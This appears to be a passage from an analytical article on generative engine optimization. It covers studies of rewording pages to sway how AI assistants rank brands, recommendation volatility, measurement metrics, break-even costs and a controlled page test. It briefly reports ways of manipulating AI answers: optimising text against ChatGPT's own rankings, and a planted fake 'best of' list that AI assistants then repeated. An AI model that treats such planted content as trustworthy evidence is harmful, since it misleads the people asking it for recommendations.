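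If the text made no difference, each of the six versions would come first about 17% of the time. The version written by a method called CORE came first for 66% to 76% of brands, and the original and the other four methods shared the rest. Wording can therefore change a ranking a great deal. But CORE had an unusual advantage because it used ChatGPT's own rankings to revise its losing texts, which a competitor could also do.

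The result was also fragile. Reversing the order of the links changed CORE's success rate on ChatGPT from 74% to 94%. Claude, which received the texts directly instead of visiting the pages, ranked CORE's version last on average. The method that adds statistics was one of the best in the 2023 paper, but an automated check flagged all 80 of its product descriptions for numbers that the specifications contradicted or didn't support.

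Real companies probably have less room to improve. These brands had no reputation, and the prompt told the assistants to use only the pages supplied. When someone asks ChatGPT for a good suitcase, it can select its own sources and already has information about famous brands.

AI answers to obscure questions may be easier to influence. In Search Engine Land's *What 4 AI search experiments reveal about attribution and buying decisions*, Lawrence Hitches of the agency StudioHawk describes publishing a list of the best landscapers in Melbourne on a fake landscaping business's website. The list appeared in AI answers within two weeks. He had no comparison group, but he hardly needed one because no one else would have recommended a fake business. Hitches concludes that appearing in AI answers means very little on its own, and he doesn't expect the trick to last.

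*Is GEO Working?* (Critchlow, 2026) reports tests that measured actual visits. Critchlow's company, SearchPilot, sells such tests. The travel company Omio changed one group of pages and compared them with similar pages it left alone. Adding text about the brand's selling points increased visits from AI assistants by 18%. Adding a summary of key points also increased these visits, but it would probably have cut Google sessions by 6.5%, so Omio dropped the summary.

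On the invented website with 100,000 Google sessions a month, a 6.5% loss is about 196 conversions. All AI assistants together bring in 112, so even doubling those conversions wouldn't make up for the loss.

### How long a recommendation lasts

A brand that AI recommends may lose the recommendation when the customer asks another question. Search Engine Journal's *62% Of AI Brand Recommendations Vanish After One Buyer Question*, by Greg Jarboe, covers a July 2026 study by Clovion AI, a company that sells visibility monitoring. Clovion ran 69,120 conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about 36 kinds of business and financial software. Each consisted of an opening question, such as which customer-management tools are best, and one follow-up.

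When Clovion repeated the first question, 90% of the recommended brands stayed on the list. When it added a detail such as "for a small team", only 28% did. The 62% in the headline is the difference between these figures, so it excludes the loss from simply asking again. Adding "for a large enterprise" had almost the same effect.

Most of this isn't random. A sensible salesperson would also suggest different software to a team of five than to a bank. A company that sells only to banks loses nothing when an assistant drops it from an answer for small teams. But being dropped is a serious loss for a company that does suit small teams, and a visibility score for the opening question won't show it.

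AI recommendations also vary a lot at random. *Explaining AI visibility* (Rijo, 2026) cites SparkToro's finding that the same prompt produces the same list of brands less than once in 100 tries. This is compatible with Clovion's 90%, because a list of ten that keeps nine names is still a different list. Visibility Labs found that 80.2% of ChatGPT's product recommendations changed when web search was turned on. Some tracking tools query AI models through a programming interface, and Hitches cites Surfer SEO's finding that the brands they recorded overlapped by as little as 24% with those that people saw on screen. A company could therefore pay to raise its score on answers that few of its customers get.

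### What Jarboe and Hunt would measure instead

Two columnists at Search Engine Journal think AI visibility is a sound aim but its metrics are flawed. Jarboe (2026), in *AI Visibility Isn't A Sham*, wants companies to apply the data-quality checks of AMEC, a trade body for measuring communications, and to test visibility scores against what customers do. He also recommends brand measures such as recall and consideration. A week earlier, Jarboe (2026), in *The AI Search Measurement Gap Brands Must Close In 2027 And Beyond*, urged companies to connect their place on AI shortlists to sign-ups and likely sales.

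Seer Interactive measured consideration by asking people which brands they would consider buying, having them research the product with AI, and asking again. One session halved the share who would consider GE, while less famous brands such as Rheem gained. Consideration is a closer measure of purchases than a count of mentions, but people don't always buy the brands they consider.

In *Visibility Gets You On The List, Evidence Helps You Stay There*, Bill Hunt (2026) argues that high visibility can conceal gaps in the evidence about a company, which weaken its recommendations as buyers ask more specific follow-up questions. In *Is GEO Visibility Delivering Business Value* (Hunt, 2026), he proposes a check called Decision Coverage, which looks for the evidence a brand still needs to earn a recommendation. He had introduced the idea earlier in Search Engine Journal's *Decision Coverage*, using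 the example of a software company that had enough authority but disappeared from recommendations for small businesses because the evidence was missing.

*Stop Fighting Over SEO and GEO* (Rüdiger, 2026) gives an example of such a gap. A plant manager asks an AI tool whether a supplier can fit dust extraction equipment to an existing plant over a weekend. The tool relies on an old distributor's page, describes the supplier as handling only new installations, and recommends two competitors. The supplier's visibility report counts this answer as a mention.

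Hunt's approach fits Clovion's results, and it would often be cheap, since getting the distributor to correct one page may take an email. But a more accurate description may not lead to extra orders. Jarboe's test against customer behaviour comes closer to measuring orders, provided there is a comparison group.

Search Engine Land objects that waiting for perfect attribution has become an excuse for doing nothing, and says marketers should estimate the financial value first. That advice is reasonable, and a break-even calculation is the simplest way to follow it.

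### What $3,000 a month has to achieve

A budget of $3,000 a month is modest by Moraru's 2026 prices. It is perhaps enough for a tracking tool and some of a freelancer's time, but agency work starts at $10,000. At $50 profit per conversion, the budget has to produce 60 extra conversions a month to break even.

On Haynes's ratios, the invented website gets 86 conversions from ChatGPT and 3,020 from Google. Sixty more would be an increase of about 70% from ChatGPT or 2% from Google. The profit on each conversion changes the picture completely:

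| Profit per conversion | Extra conversions needed | Increase if all come from ChatGPT | Increase if all come from Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 300 | 349% | 9.9% |
| $50 | 60 | 70% | 2.0% |
| $150 | 20 | 23% | 0.7% |
| $500 | 6 | 7% | 0.2% |
| $2,000 | 1.5 | 1.7% | 0.05% |

Omio's 18% roughly indicates what is achievable, though it comes from a successful test, and other tests fail. If the invented website raised conversions from all AI assistants by 18%, it would gain about 20 a month. It would lose $2,000 a month if each conversion brought $50 in profit, break even at $150 and make $7,000 at $500.

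These figures include only customers who click a link in an assistant. To break even at $50, the company would need 40 more customers who read a recommendation but arrived some other way, or two for every one it can trace. If recommendations are worth 6 to 22 times what analytics software shows, as the earlier estimate from browsing data suggests they may be, that would be more than enough. But that estimate covers recommendations brands already get, and nobody has measured whether analytics software misses as much of the value of recommendations won through GEO.

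The bottom rows of the table also make the spending look slightly more worthwhile than it would be, because people buy expensive things less often. If the same website sold industrial machines and converted a tenth as many visitors, AI assistants would bring it 11 conversions a month. An 18% increase would add two, and each would have to earn $1,500.

### A test with a comparison group

The owner of the invented website could run a more careful version of Anderson's page test. Suppose she has 400 product pages. She pairs pages that get similar traffic and tosses a coin to decide which page in each pair to rewrite. She treats both groups the same in every other way, then compares the two months before the change with the two months after:

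**Effect = change on the rewritten pages − change on the untouched pages**

If AI visits rise from 730 to 900 on the rewritten pages and from 730 to 770 on the others, the increases are 23% and 5%, and she can attribute about 18 percentage points to the rewriting. She should make the same calculation for Google sessions, to catch a loss like the one Omio avoided.

The test is better at measuring visits than sales. With 730 AI visits per group in each period, and only ordinary random variation, she would have an 80% chance of detecting an increase of about 23%. Conversions from AI assistants are so few that they would have to rise by about 70% to be detected, while a change of about 2% would be enough for Google sessions. Real traffic varies more than this, so these are best-case figures. She would do well to judge the test by visits and estimate the money from her usual profit per visit.

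It also helps to ask each assistant several times about products from both groups, with the details real buyers give. If the answers don't change, a rise in visits probably has another cause.

The page test would miss anyone who remembers the company's name and goes to its homepage, which belongs to neither group. To include these customers, a company with several brands or product lines could choose half of them at random for GEO work, then compare total sales and branded searches. Zahir Hasan, Clovion's chief operating officer, described a similar test to Jarboe, in which a company would change one brand's public description of itself and check whether assistants' answers about that brand changed relative to their answers about brands left alone. Clovion hasn't run the test, and Hasan has no data on how quickly assistants respond to new content, so two months may be too short.

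A website with 10,000 Google sessions would get about 73 AI visits a month, and the same test could reliably detect an increase in those visits only if they roughly doubled. Its owner is better off correcting outdated facts and filling gaps in the product pages, which takes a few hours and also helps visitors from Google.
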